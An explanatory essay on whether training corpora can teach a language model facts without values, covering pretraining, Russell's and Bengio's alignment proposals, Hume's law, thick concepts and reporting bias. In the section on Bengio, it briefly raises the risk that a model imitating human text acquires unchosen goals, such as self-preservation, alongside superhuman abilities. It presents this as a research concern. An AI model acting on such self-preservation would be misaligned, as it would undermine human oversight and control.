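# Can text from books and the internet teach an AI about the world without teaching it values?

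## What would it mean for text to be free of normative content?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Most of what it learns about the world comes from its corpus, the books, web pages and other writing its developers train it on. Much of this writing has normative content, meaning that the writer says, implies or presupposes that something is good, bad, required or forbidden. In descriptive writing, the writer reports how things are without saying how they should be. Some plans for safe AI assume that a system can learn about the world from text and get its aims from somewhere else, which works only if the descriptive content of text can be separated from the normative content.

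An encyclopedia entry might run like this:

> On 16 August 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in St Peter's Field, Manchester, to call for parliamentary reform. Magistrates ordered the arrest of the speakers, and cavalry rode into the crowd with sabres drawn. Eighteen people died and hundreds were injured. The Peterloo Massacre became a landmark in the struggle for the vote.

The author doesn't call anything right or wrong, but some of the entry's words carry judgements. "Massacre" is a thick term, a word that both describes and evaluates. "Reform" suggests that the change would have been an improvement, and "struggle" lends some dignity to one side. A writer who sided with the magistrates could have described the same afternoon as the dispersal of a riotous assembly. An editor could replace all these words with flatter ones, such as "the deaths at St Peter's Field" and "a change in the franchise",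 but the choice of what to include would still reflect a judgement about what matters. The author left out Manchester's weather and cotton prices that day, supposing, surely correctly, that readers care more about the deaths.

Arguments over whether text is "value-free" tend to run four claims together:

- The text states judgements. Somebody has written in it that the magistrates acted wrongly.
- Its words presuppose judgements, as "massacre" does in a sentence that only gives a date.
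- Its choice of subject reflects judgements about what deserves a record.
- Training on the text changes how a model judges.

Deleting sentences removes stated verdicts, and rewording may remove loaded terms, but editing single sentences doesn't change the choice of subject. Whether training on a text teaches a model values is a question about the model, so only an experiment can settle it, and the model's values may not match the verdicts in the text. A model might be trained on ten thousand editorials on Peterloo and learn only who thought what. Another corpus might consist of sober, accurate reports of crowds that turned violent, with no reports of soldiers attacking crowds. That corpus has a slant, a systematic lean in the judgements it carries, although it contains no verdicts or lies. A model trained on it could plausibly end up judging crowds harshly.

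### What a model learns by predicting

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A program splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. For example, if the text reads "the Peterloo Massacre" and the model gave "Massacre" a probability of 0.5 after "the Peterloo", the penalty is about 0.7. If the model gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of writing.

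The penalty depends on how well the model predicts the text, regardless of whether the text is true or good. A model does well by predicting "massacre" in a radical newspaper of 1819 and "riot" in a loyalist one, so pretraining favours a model that infers who is writing. This teaches the model about people's values and also trains it to write as those people would.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They may write good answers to questions and apply the same penalty as before. They may also use a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another model grade them, and the weights are adjusted to make highly graded answers more likely. Developers try to give a model the conduct they want mostly at this stage. But both stages change the same weights, and fine-tuning starts from the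 weights that pretraining produced, so the two stages do not separate knowledge from aims in the way the safety plans need.

The effect of pretraining also depends on whether a system represents values or adopts them. A system represents a value when it has the information that some people hold it, and adopts the value when it acts or judges by it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that watches his morning routine. The robot should learn that he sometimes wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself. Russell is discussing inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the aims behind someone's behaviour. The simple versions assume that the robot will adopt those aims, which does no harm when it learns to fly a helicopter from an expert pilot but is a mistake in the coffee example. Russell says this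 is easy to fix by making sure that the robot associates the preference with the human and not with itself.

This is probably easy in the designs he has in mind, because the preferences sit in their own part of the program and an engineer decides whose they are. A pretrained language model has no separate part built in for preferences. The same weights that hold the information that a loyalist would write "riot" also produce the model's own text. If someone asks a model what the Manchester magistrates thought of the meeting and it answers that they saw a riot, it has only shown that it represents their view. If it also says there was a riot when someone asks what happened, or marks down a pupil's essay for using the word "massacre", it has adopted their view and is judging by it.

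### Two hopes for the written record

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to have. Many of their designs separate a model of the world from a set of aims. This is appealing because engineers could inspect or replace the aims without changing what the system knows, and the system could learn more while keeping the same aims.

Yoshua Bengio (2025), in his keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, wants that separation to be total. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) He reasons that, except by mistake, an AI can do serious harm only if it has both the capability and the intention. Capability will probably keep growing, so long-run safety depends on controlling intentions. He worries about goals that nobody chose, some of which arise in reinforcement learning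 and others in pretraining, where models learn to imitate people. So he asks whether one can "completely disentangle goals from understanding of the world", and concedes that humans can't. He draws a comparison with the laws of physics, which have no preference for one state of the world over another, and argues that a very good simulator of them would be trustworthy for that reason.

A model of the world has to include people and their goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system can model agents scientifically without being an agent itself. The paper proposes training a system, called Scientist AI, to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. It warns that imitation could be dangerous even if the training text contained no villains, because an AI that picked up human goals from completing text could combine an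 ordinary instinct for self-preservation, or ordinary moral flaws, with superhuman abilities.

The physics comparison fits the finished predictor better than its training data. Physicists get their data from instruments, whereas Bengio means to use the same data as today's leading models, including text people wrote to promote an agenda. The predictor also can't be ignorant of values, because he wants it to estimate whether a proposed action would do harm, and that requires knowing what people count as harm. When a listener asked where human values would enter, he replied that society should decide what is right and wrong, hopefully democratically, with humans defining the red lines. The hope is therefore for a system that represents values as well as it represents anything else but doesn't adopt any of them.

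Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour, so the normative content of books is the useful part. He observes that books, films and broadcasts are almost entirely about "people doing things (and other people being upset about it)". In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he adds that people learn about each other from novels by seeing what the characters choose and sometimes why. A machine could similarly build a general prior, or starting estimate of what humans tend to prefer, and then refine it for each person it deals with.

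Some of Russell's evidence contains no judgements. Sumerian records of copper ingots traded for sacks of barley give some insight into what people wanted. He also imagines an alien who walks through the houses of Earth while everyone is on holiday. From the carpets and the vases in the middle of tables, the alien begins to work out what the owners like and what they would rather avoid. If Russell is right, a model trained on a corpus stripped of normative content would still learn about many human values, even from an inventory of furniture. Removing the normative content could at most keep the model from adopting those values.

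He doesn't expect this to be a problem. The record includes propaganda, fiction and politicians' pronouncements, but he says a machine should interpret what people tell it "as moves in a game rather than as statements of fact". He also expects that machines that study human motives won't copy human sins, just as criminologists don't become criminals by studying crime. He gives the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that observes the official will learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and it will find ways to help him without making anyone else worse off.

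In that example, though, the machine couldn't learn to grant the wish and drop the bribe just by observing the official's conduct. It does so because it is designed to satisfy preferences and, at least as a first approach, to treat everyone equally. Russell resists the charge that this amounts to installing a morality. In a reply that Nathan Gardels prints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell denies that anyone he knows in the field wants to put one universal set of values into a machine. He considers "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, and he talks of preferences because the word sounds less judgemental. Still, the rule that machines ought to serve people's preferences is normative, and the designer supplies it. Russell and Bengio therefore both want a system that can learn what people value without adopting those values just because it has learned them. They disagree about whether the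 values in the text are mainly a source of danger or a source of evidence.

### Weber on studying values

More than a century ago, social scientists were already debating whether human scholars should meet the same requirement. In *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), Max Weber separated knowledge of what "is" from knowledge of what "should be". He held that empirical science can show a person which means would achieve his end, what he would have to sacrifice for it, and whether his ideals are consistent, but not what he should do. In Weber's view, each person must decide by his own will and conscience whether to hold to his ideals.

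Weber returned to the subject in a 1917 essay, collected in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. Some of his opponents had taken him to mean that science must not study values, a misreading he found almost inconceivable, since sociology and much of economics study little else. He demanded that investigators separate the facts, including the evaluations of the people they study, from their own view of whether those facts are satisfactory. An investigator studying a norm is concerned with its "existence" and not its "validity".

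Weber uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between adopting a norm and representing it. A statistician counting the errors in other people's calculations relies on the multiplication table as correct when he does his own sums. In the calculations he is studying, he treats the same table only as a rule that these people learned at school and follow more or less closely. If their group accepted a different, mistaken table, he would have to score them by that one. His work goes wrong if he confuses the two uses. Understanding a view in this way doesn't commit anyone to it, and Weber thought it at least as likely to show people why they cannot agree.

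He conceded that values guide the choice of subject. Social scientists pick problems that bear on what people care about, but he thought this didn't justify putting evaluations into the findings. Most philosophers of science would agree that values can guide the choice of subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes four stages at which values may affect research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and spreading and using the results. The dispute is about the second and third. Accepting the influence of values on the choice of subject is probably harder to justify for a training corpus. The reader of a book on strikes knows that somebody decided to write about strikes, whereas a model in pretraining gets the chosen subjects, in the proportions in which people chose them, as nearly its whole sample of the world.

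Weber also knew that a speaker can press a preference with special force by seeming to make no judgement and "letting the facts speak for themselves". He thought this the most abhorrent abuse a lecturer could commit. He found openly passionate lecturers, such as the historian Treitschke, easier to tolerate because students could hear the passion and allow for it. If something similar is true of language models, the editorials in a corpus may influence a model's judgement less than the calm reference works do. This is a guess based on an argument about students, who could hear the lecturer's tone of voice.

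Many social scientists have since given up on Weber's ideal, according to Martyn Hammersley (2017), who defends it as mostly sound and blames its rejection largely on misconceptions. Some philosophers argue that the language people use for human affairs describes and evaluates at once, so a neutral paraphrase always loses something. Bengio holds that a system can still learn how the world works, including people, without acquiring goals of its own. Russell would leave the values in the text and have the machine attribute them to the people who hold them. Researchers can also set aside the philosophy of language and ask only whether a model judges differently after training on one corpus than on another.

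## Can factual statements be separated from normative ones?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" in every sentence. He thought the change was hard to notice but mattered a great deal. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, the writer should explain how it could follow from premises "entirely different from it". Philosophers have shortened the passage to "no ought from is", which many of them call Hume's law.

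If Hume's law holds, descriptive statements alone never entail a norm, so a reader who drew only valid conclusions from a purely descriptive corpus would never arrive at one. A developer could then separate the descriptive sentences from the normative ones and train only on the descriptive ones.

Hume's point was about logic, and it was sound for the logic he knew. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, notes that Hume was probably thinking of syllogisms, and every term in the conclusion of a valid syllogism also appears in its premises. "God commands people to rest on Sundays" implies that people ought to rest on Sundays only with the added moral premise that people ought to do what God commands. Modern logic has more kinds of inference, and the logician Arthur Prior used one of them in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960) to attack Hume's law, which he had defended in a 1949 book.

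### Prior's dilemma

An "either … or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is true. Prior's example starts from the fact that the English commonly drink tea. It follows that either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

An example shows why this is awkward for Hume. Statement D, "the crowd in St Peter's Field was armed", is factual, and statement N, "the magistrates ought to resign", is normative. The mixed statement "D or N" is "either the crowd was armed or the magistrates ought to resign", and it must be either normative or not.

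1. Suppose it is normative. D entails it, and D is factual, so a fact has entailed a normative statement.
2. Suppose it isn't normative. Put it next to "the crowd was not armed", which isn't normative either. Together they entail that the magistrates ought to resign, so premises with no normative content have entailed a norm.

Hume's law, which says that normative conclusions can't be derived from factual premises alone, fails either way. The argument assumes only that every statement is either factual or normative, and that the negation of a factual statement is also factual.

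People write mixed sentences, although seldom in the form Prior used. "Unless the crowd was armed, the magistrates ought to resign" is logically equivalent to the example, and a newspaper could easily have printed it in 1819. A program that sorts a corpus sentence by sentence has to classify it as either descriptive or normative. If the program keeps it as descriptive, and a witness statement elsewhere in the corpus records that nobody carried weapons, the two sentences together imply that the magistrates ought to resign, although each passed the filter. If the program discards it as normative, it removes a sentence that would follow from a plain report that the crowd was armed.

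Pigden credits Lloyd Humberstone with seeing that this difficulty extends beyond ethics to any attempt to divide statements into categories so that nobody can reason from one into another. The obvious remedy for a developer is to put mixed sentences in a third category and discard them along with the normative ones. This would lose some information, since conditional judgements are good evidence of what people cared about, but the AI could no longer combine the newspaper's statement with the witness's. The philosophers who answered Prior have shown more exactly why something like this works.

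### Two ways to save Hume's law

Pigden replies that Prior's inference is just as valid if "are hedgehogs" replaces "ought to be shot": if tea-drinking is common in England, then either it is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Nobody would take this as evidence that facts about tea have consequences for hedgehogs. Pigden calls "ought to be shot" vacuous relative to the inference, because any other expression of the same grammatical type can replace it throughout the conclusion and the inference will stay valid.

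He then proves that a predicate can't occur non-vacuously in a valid conclusion unless it also occurs in the premises. Suppose "hedgehog" occurred non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid inference but not in its premises. Replacing it with some other predicate, say "teapot", would then make the inference invalid, so in some situation the premises would be true and the teapot version of the conclusion false. Because the premises don't mention hedgehogs, they would still be true in that situation if "hedgehog" meant "teapot". But the original conclusion would then be false, so the inference wasn't valid.

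Hume's law is the special case in which the missing word is "ought". Inferring "D or N" from D does not produce a real norm, because the N is vacuous. The N is no longer vacuous when "D or N" is combined with "not D" to infer N, because the conclusion depends on it. That inference produces a norm, but only from premises that already contain one.

Pigden's proof works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog". Logicians who study obligation usually treat it as a logical word, like "not" or "necessarily", and in their standard systems some statements containing "ought" follow from no premises at all. Pigden rejects these systems, partly because they imply that people ought to keep tautologies true, which he considers nonsense. Gerhard Schurz later proved a similar result that holds when "ought" is treated as a logical word.

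Gillian Russell proves the law in a different way in *How to prove Hume's Law* (2022) and, at greater length, in her book *Barriers to entailment* (2023). Logicians test whether premises entail a conclusion by looking for a model, a simplified possible situation, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. To handle "ought", they add a set of ideal worlds to the model. "The magistrates ought to resign" is true if the magistrates resign in every ideal world. She keeps the facts fixed and changes only which worlds are ideal. "The crowd was armed" then keeps its truth value, but "The magistrates ought to resign" can go from true to false.

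She therefore calls a set of premises descriptive if no change of ideals can turn it from true to false. She proves that such a set entails a normative conclusion only if, given those premises, the conclusion would stay true under every change of ideals. This exception covers the first half of Prior's dilemma, because if the crowd was armed, then "either the crowd was armed or the magistrates ought to resign" is true whatever the ideals are. In the second half, the premises are that mixed statement and "the crowd was not armed". They can be true together only if the magistrates ought to resign, so a change of ideals can make the mixed statement false, which means the premises are not descriptive as a set.

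Pigden (2025), reviewing *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that the book classifies whole sets of premises, whereas he and Schurz classify single sentences. Classifying sets is probably more useful for thinking about a corpus. The newspaper's sentence adds a call for resignations to a corpus that records that the crowd was unarmed, but adds nothing to one that records that it was armed. A program that scores one sentence or document at a time can't tell which case applies, so to be safe it has to discard every mixed sentence.

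So Hume's law is true in several careful versions, and a sufficiently strict filter could produce a corpus that entails no norms. This is much weaker than it sounds, because Gillian Russell's theorem is only about deduction. The theorem also shows that no set of particular statements entails a universal one, and that no set of statements about the past entails anything about the future. Yet people use induction to learn general truths from particular cases and to make good guesses about the future.

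A language model also learns by induction. It trains on particular texts, all written in the past, and learns to continue texts that nobody has written yet. If the barrier between past and future doesn't prevent this, we can't rely on the same kind of barrier between "is" and "ought" to prevent the model from picking up norms.

Pigden uses the same comparison to argue that Hume's law doesn't show that value judgements aren't factual, or are neither true nor false, as some philosophers have thought. Claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past, but nobody thinks they lack a truth value for that reason. The proof leaves open whether there are moral facts and whether non-moral facts determine them. A principle linking the two kinds of fact might be true without being a truth of logic, but someone would still have to add it as a premise before a value judgement could follow.

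### Words that describe and judge at once

The sentences discussed so far contain "ought" or another plainly normative word that a filter could look for. Thick terms, such as "rude", are harder to filter because they describe and evaluate at once. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that such terms let people legitimately move from "is" to "ought". She thought that anyone who accepted that somebody had caused offence by showing a lack of respect, but denied that the behaviour was rude, would be contradicting himself. Since "rude" expresses condemnation, the description would then entail an evaluation.

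R. M. Hare objected that Foot's reasoning about "rude" would also apply to ethnic slurs. Someone who accepts that a man comes from Germany would have to accept a contemptuous word for Germans, and with it the contempt. Hare thought that people who don't share the contempt use the neutral word instead, and that a neutral counterpart of "rude" is at least possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that this doesn't quite answer Foot, because a word can still apply when someone avoids using it. A dried plum is still a prune, even to a person who hates the word "prune" and prefers to say "dried plum".

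Hare identified the question that matters for editing a corpus, which is whether words like "cruel" have neutral counterparts. If a neutral word applies to exactly the acts people call cruel, an editor can substitute it and remove only the disapproval.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that some evaluative words have no purely descriptive counterpart. He imagined an outsider watching a community that uses such a word, for instance "cruel". If a purely descriptive feature settled where the word applies, the outsider could find that feature and predict how people there would use the word in new cases, without even trying to make sense of the community's disapproval. McDowell found it implausible that this could always be done.

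People call it cruel to whip a horse, to mock a stammer, or to promise a child a visit that will never happen. Only some of these acts cause physical pain, and a surgeon can cause more pain than any of them without being cruel, so the outsider can't identify cruelty by pain alone. If McDowell is right, only someone who understands why people mind these acts can see what they have in common. Philosophers call this claim shapelessness, because the cases would share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms.

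Hare thought an outsider could predict how people use a value word without sharing the value. In his example, a hard-bitten man doesn't value kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. When he meets someone with slightly different qualities, he can predict that people who esteem the familiar ones will probably esteem these too, and so will call that person kind. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare misses the point by assuming that "kind" has a descriptive sense, when McDowell's question is whether it has one. Hare's man also makes his prediction by thinking about what other people esteem, which McDowell doesn't allow his outsider to do.

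This disagreement is smaller than it looks when the question is what an AI learns from text. McDowell says explicitly that an outsider who doesn't share the community's attitude need have no difficulty predicting how the word is used. Bernard Williams, who took up the argument, required only that an anthropologist "grasp imaginatively" the word's point. In the terms used here, the outsider has to represent the value but needn't adopt it. So even if McDowell is right, a system could use "cruel" correctly without being against cruelty. But it couldn't learn the word from a corpus with no information about what people object to.

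A language model's ability to label new cases as cruel about as well as people do would not refute McDowell either. Unlike his outsider, the model has read millions of pages in which people explain, often at length, why they disapprove of something.

Hilary Putnam used the argument in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to reject the dichotomy. If "cruel" both states a fact about a person and criticises him, then facts and values can't be two separate kinds of thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong version of the dichotomy, on which evaluations can't state facts at all, from a weak one, on which "descriptive" just means "not evaluative". Thick terms are a serious problem for the strong version, but an editor of training text only needs the weak one. It may well be a fact that the governor of a prison was cruel, but a sentence stating this still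 has normative content, and the editor still wants to know whether he can replace it.

### Three replies to McDowell

McDowell's main target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and don't state facts. Blomberg reconstructs the argument in four premises:

- People genuinely apply at least some moral concepts, and aren't merely letting off steam when they use them.
- If non-cognitivism is true, genuinely applying a concept means picking out a natural kind of thing, one that is there whatever anybody feels about it.
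- An outsider could in principle learn to recognise any such kind.
- There is at least one genuine moral concept whose use the outsider couldn't master.

If non-cognitivism is true, at least one of these premises must be false. Hare rejected the fourth. Simon Blackburn, also a non-cognitivist, rejects the second. He thinks people can use a moral word seriously and consistently even if it doesn't follow a natural kind, so his view doesn't depend on whether the outsider succeeds. He also rejects Hare's analysis of thick terms into two components. Blomberg concludes that the argument is remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often. That may be fair to its use against non-cognitivism, but an editor's problem is with the fourth premise, which Blackburn's answer doesn't refute.

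Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) keep the idea that a thick term has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but they combine the two in more complex ways. In their first pattern, the word's meaning only partly specifies the description. Calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good and that some properties that distributions can have make it good, without specifying which ones. In their second pattern, the description also contains an evaluation. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm to himself for the sake of goods that outweigh that harm, so nobody can pick out the courageous acts without judging which goods are worth the risk. Elstein and Hurka can therefore agree with McDowell that the outsider would fail, and still hold that thick terms are built from simpler parts.

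*Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the question of how thick terms combine description and evaluation from the question of whether the evaluation is inherent to them at all. Väyrynen thinks that it isn't part of their meaning and that speakers convey it by using them. Words such as "lewd" and "chaste" make this view attractive. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a bawdy cabaret act may be as reluctant to call it "not lewd" as to call it "lewd", because either answer seems to accept that lewdness would be a fault.

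### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose that a history book contains this sentence:

> The governor's cruelty turned the town against him.

An editor who wants neutral wording might replace it with this one:

> The governor had prisoners flogged and halved their bread ration, and the town turned against him.

The new sentence contains no verdict and gives more information about what the governor did. But the original also explained the town's anger by something the flogging and the bread had in common, while the new sentence only lists the events in order.

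If Hare is right, the editor could do better by finding or inventing a neutral word that covers the same acts as "cruelty". This would remove the author's disapproval without changing the explanation.

McDowell's argument implies that no such word exists. Any one cruel act has a neutral description, so the editor can always rewrite a report of a single event. But rewriting generalisations about cruelty loses information. A reader who had seen only lists of floggings and rations wouldn't know that the town would also have turned against a governor who made a widow beg for her husband's body. The rewritten corpus would still contain every event, but it would be worse for learning how people react to them.

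On Elstein and Hurka's second pattern, "cruel" might mean roughly that an act is bad because it causes suffering that no good at stake could justify. (This example is only an illustration, since they analyse other words.) The editor can easily delete "bad", but "that no good at stake could justify" is also a judgement. If he deletes that too, he is left with "causes suffering", which the town's dentist also does without being cruel.

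Blackburn's position suggests a different repair. If people's disapproval is all that unites cruel acts, the editor can report that disapproval as a fact about the town: "The governor treated prisoners in ways that the townspeople thought cruel, and they turned against him." This keeps the explanation but attributes the judgment to the townspeople instead of the author. The repair also works quite well on the other views, but the reader still has to know what "cruel" means.

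On Väyrynen's view, replacing a word like "cruel" with a neutral synonym would preserve the sentence's literal meaning. But if people convey the evaluation through their use of the word, a synonym used in the same places, alongside the same complaints and apologies, would probably acquire the same tone. This is a problem for training on rewritten text, because a language model learns only from how words are used. It makes little difference to the model whether a philosopher would count the reproach in "cruel" as part of its meaning or as something speakers add.

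Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge a text loses when it is rewritten in neutral terms. On Hare's view it needn't lose any, while on McDowell's it loses much of what people know about each other. Neither view implies that a reader who understands a disapproving word must share the disapproval.

### Finding thick terms by counting

Anyone who wants to rewrite the thick terms in a corpus must first find them, and philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions to do so. Computational linguists have long had dictionaries that score words as pleasant or unpleasant, but these scores don't distinguish words that evaluate something from words that merely have pleasant or unpleasant associations. In one such dictionary, which uses a scale from −1 to +1, "sunny" and "honest" both score +0.76, even though calling a day sunny doesn't praise it. Similarly, "moldy" and "rude" both score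 −0.71.

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) tried a simple alternative in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*. "Truly honest" sounds natural but "truly sunny" sounds odd, so they guessed that writers use "truly" and "really" mostly to stress an evaluation. They chose 45 adjectives: 6 thin ones, which evaluate with little or no description, such as "good" and "awful"; 20 thick ones; 10 that merely have pleasant or unpleasant associations, such as "sunny" and "homeless"; and 9 plain descriptive ones, such as "wooden". Then they counted how often each adjective follows "truly" or "really" in the Corpus of Contemporary American English.

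For each adjective, they divided the number of times it follows "truly" by its total number of uses, then divided the result by the average for all 45 adjectives. They did the same for "really" and took the mean of the two figures. An adjective that follows these words at the average rate therefore scores 1. Thin adjectives averaged 2.31, thick moral ones such as "generous" 0.99, and other thick ones such as "boring" 1.75. Adjectives with mere associations averaged 0.25 and descriptive ones 0.22. The frequency of "very", used as a control, did not correlate with the scores, so the scores don't just reflect which adjectives come in degrees.

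The team left out two extreme scorers, "awful" and "disgusting", and used the score to sort the other 43 words into evaluative and non-evaluative. This classified 90.7% of them correctly, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the larger class. Two of the four errors were "rich" and "loud", which were classed as evaluative because people so often put "really" in front of them. The other two were "friendly" and "cruel", which were classed as non-evaluative.

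The method fails on "cruel", the stock example of a thick term. The test used only 43 words, so each mistake lowers the accuracy by more than two percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.9% to 97.4%. The researchers also judged correctness against their own sorting of the words, which they based on intuition and the philosophical literature. Still, they have decent evidence that how people use an adjective reflects whether it is evaluative. This fits Väyrynen's view and its rivals equally well, since a word that evaluates by its meaning would show the same pattern of use.

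The score would be of limited use for cleaning a corpus. It covers only adjectives, so it would miss nouns such as "massacre". It also gives each word a single value regardless of context. When the team repeated the count for six adjectives on the website Reddit, the score for "generous" rose from 0.63 to 1.51, which suggests that how evaluative a word is depends on who is writing. The score also couldn't distinguish a historian who calls a king cruel from one who reports that the king's enemies called him cruel.

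Experiments test more directly whether a word's evaluation can be separated from its description. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter presented what they describe as the first empirical study of the question. The usual method is to test whether a speaker can withdraw the evaluation, for example by calling someone honest and adding that this isn't meant as praise. If the word only suggested the evaluation, people should accept this as easily as they accept a speaker withdrawing other suggestions. Later work by the same pair, cited by Reuter and colleagues, found that speakers can withdraw the evaluation more easily from positive terms than from negative ones. Neutral rewriting may therefore work better on praise than on blame, although editors probably worry most about negative words like "cruel".

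### What Wikipedia's editors changed

Wikipedia's volunteers have been rewriting text in neutral words on a large scale for years. The site asks them to write from a neutral point of view and keeps all earlier versions of each article, so researchers can see which words editors objected to and what they replaced them with. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected 7,464 articles whose neutrality somebody had disputed. They kept 16,819 short edits from revisions whose comments mentioned the neutrality policy, and classified a sample of 100 by hand.

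| What was wrong with the wording | Share of edits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It belonged to one side of a dispute | 38% | forces "liberated" eastern Jerusalem | "captured" |
| It implied more than a plainer word would | 25% | he "murdered" three policemen | "killed" |
| It added subjective force | 19% | "fantastic" reproductions | "accurate" |
| The verb of saying cast doubt or lent weight | 11% | he "claimed" that the press is liberal | "stated" |
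| It hedged too much or too little | 4% | a "possibly higher" standard of living | "higher" |
| The verb presupposed that something was true | 3% | research "revealed" an effect | "indicated" |

Some of these edits remove normative content. "Liberated", for example, implies that the capture was good. Others remove words that affect what the reader believes. "Claimed" casts doubt on what the speaker says without judging him good or bad, and "revealed" encourages the reader to accept a finding. The last three rows make up 18% of the sample, so a filter that detected only praise and blame would miss a fair amount of what editors consider biased.

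Whether a verb of this kind is neutral also depends on the facts. Recasens and colleagues point out that "revealed" is unbiased when all reliable sources accept the finding and biased when only one side does. "Galileo claimed that the Earth goes round the Sun" would be strange in a modern encyclopedia. An editor therefore has to decide what is true, or at least beyond dispute, before choosing a neutral verb. Even the standard replacements aren't equally neutral. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* advises that "said" is more neutral than "stated", which sounds more definitive.

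The researchers then tested how hard it is to find the word that makes a sentence biased. They took 230 sentences in which an editor had changed a single word, and asked ten people recruited online to name the biased word in each. Individual answers matched the editor's choice 30% of the time, and the most popular answer for each sentence matched it 37% of the time. A statistical model trained on other edits matched it 34% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing and 10% for looking for words on Wikipedia's list of words to avoid.

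Both the people and the program had most trouble with words that are loaded only within one topic. Shown the sentence "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", they picked "eschew". The editor had instead replaced "orthodox", which implies that one side's theology is correct, with "mainstream trinitarian". Readers need to know about the dispute to recognise the judgement in the word. The researchers also compiled a list of 654 words that editors had repeatedly removed. Standard lists of subjective and emotional words omitted 433 of them, including "abortion", "same-sex" and "execute".

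Detection has improved since that old program. *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (Hube and Fetahu, 2018) describes a neural network trained to flag biased statements. About 92% of the statements it flagged had been labelled biased by people. Today's language models encode far more knowledge of theological quarrels than either system did, and would very likely do better still. But lack of skill doesn't fully explain the low human scores. The ten people agreed with each other only 41% of the time, and the right answer was whatever one Wikipedia editor had decided to change. A better detector can learn to predict those decisions, but that doesn't make them neutral when readers disagree about which words express a judgement.

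The man who "murdered three policemen" was the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. "Murdered" condemns him, and it also conveys that the killings were unlawful and premeditated. The editor who changed it to "killed" removed both the condemnation and that information, much as McDowell would have expected, though a longer paraphrase could have restored the information. Most readers will still infer the condemnation from the rest of the sentence, which the editor left unchanged and which says that the colony then proclaimed Kelly a wanted outlaw.

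## If every sentence were true and neutrally worded, would the choice of what to record still carry values?

Suppose Wikipedia's editors replaced every loaded word with a neutral one and deleted every false statement. The encyclopedia would still contain only what somebody thought worth writing down, and people don't write down a representative sample of what happens.

### Murdered, breathed, hugged, blinked

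In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured how poorly text reflects the frequency of events, using Google's phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034, "hugged" 610,040 and "blinked" 390,692. If these counts matched how often each event happens, people would murder about four times as often as they breathe. Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

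They also compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with mentions of crashes in the text. Cars crashed about once every 390,000 miles, motorcycles once every 120,000 and aeroplanes once every 80 million. Yet plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 0.4 mentions for each car crash, 2.7 for each motorcycle crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough, since people on the web also write about other years and countries, but they are precise enough to show a difference this large.

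Gordon and Van Durme offer two main explanations. One is that people leave out what their readers already expect. Nobody writes about "the man with two legs", and a writer who reports that a suicide bomber blew himself up needn't add that he died. The other is that people report what they value, even when it isn't surprising. Journalists covering a forest fire report how many houses burned and how many people died, but seldom how many deer died. People also leave out unusual facts that nobody cares about, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.

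Only the second explanation involves values. People leave out breathing because everyone knows about it, and the omission implies no moral view. Punctuality is a better example of a judgement affecting what people record. "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Some uses of "was late" must refer to the hour rather than a person, but Gordon and Van Durme also report that KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims about people from text, found 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 that a person may be on time. Lateness is probably less common than punctuality, which would explain part of the gap. People also blame each other for being late and complain about it in writing.

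(KNEXT's results reverse the order of murder and breathing, with 16,890 instances against 41,215, partly because the program throws away any claim about murder that doesn't mention a victim. The exact ranking depends on how one counts. Murder is hugely over-reported either way.)

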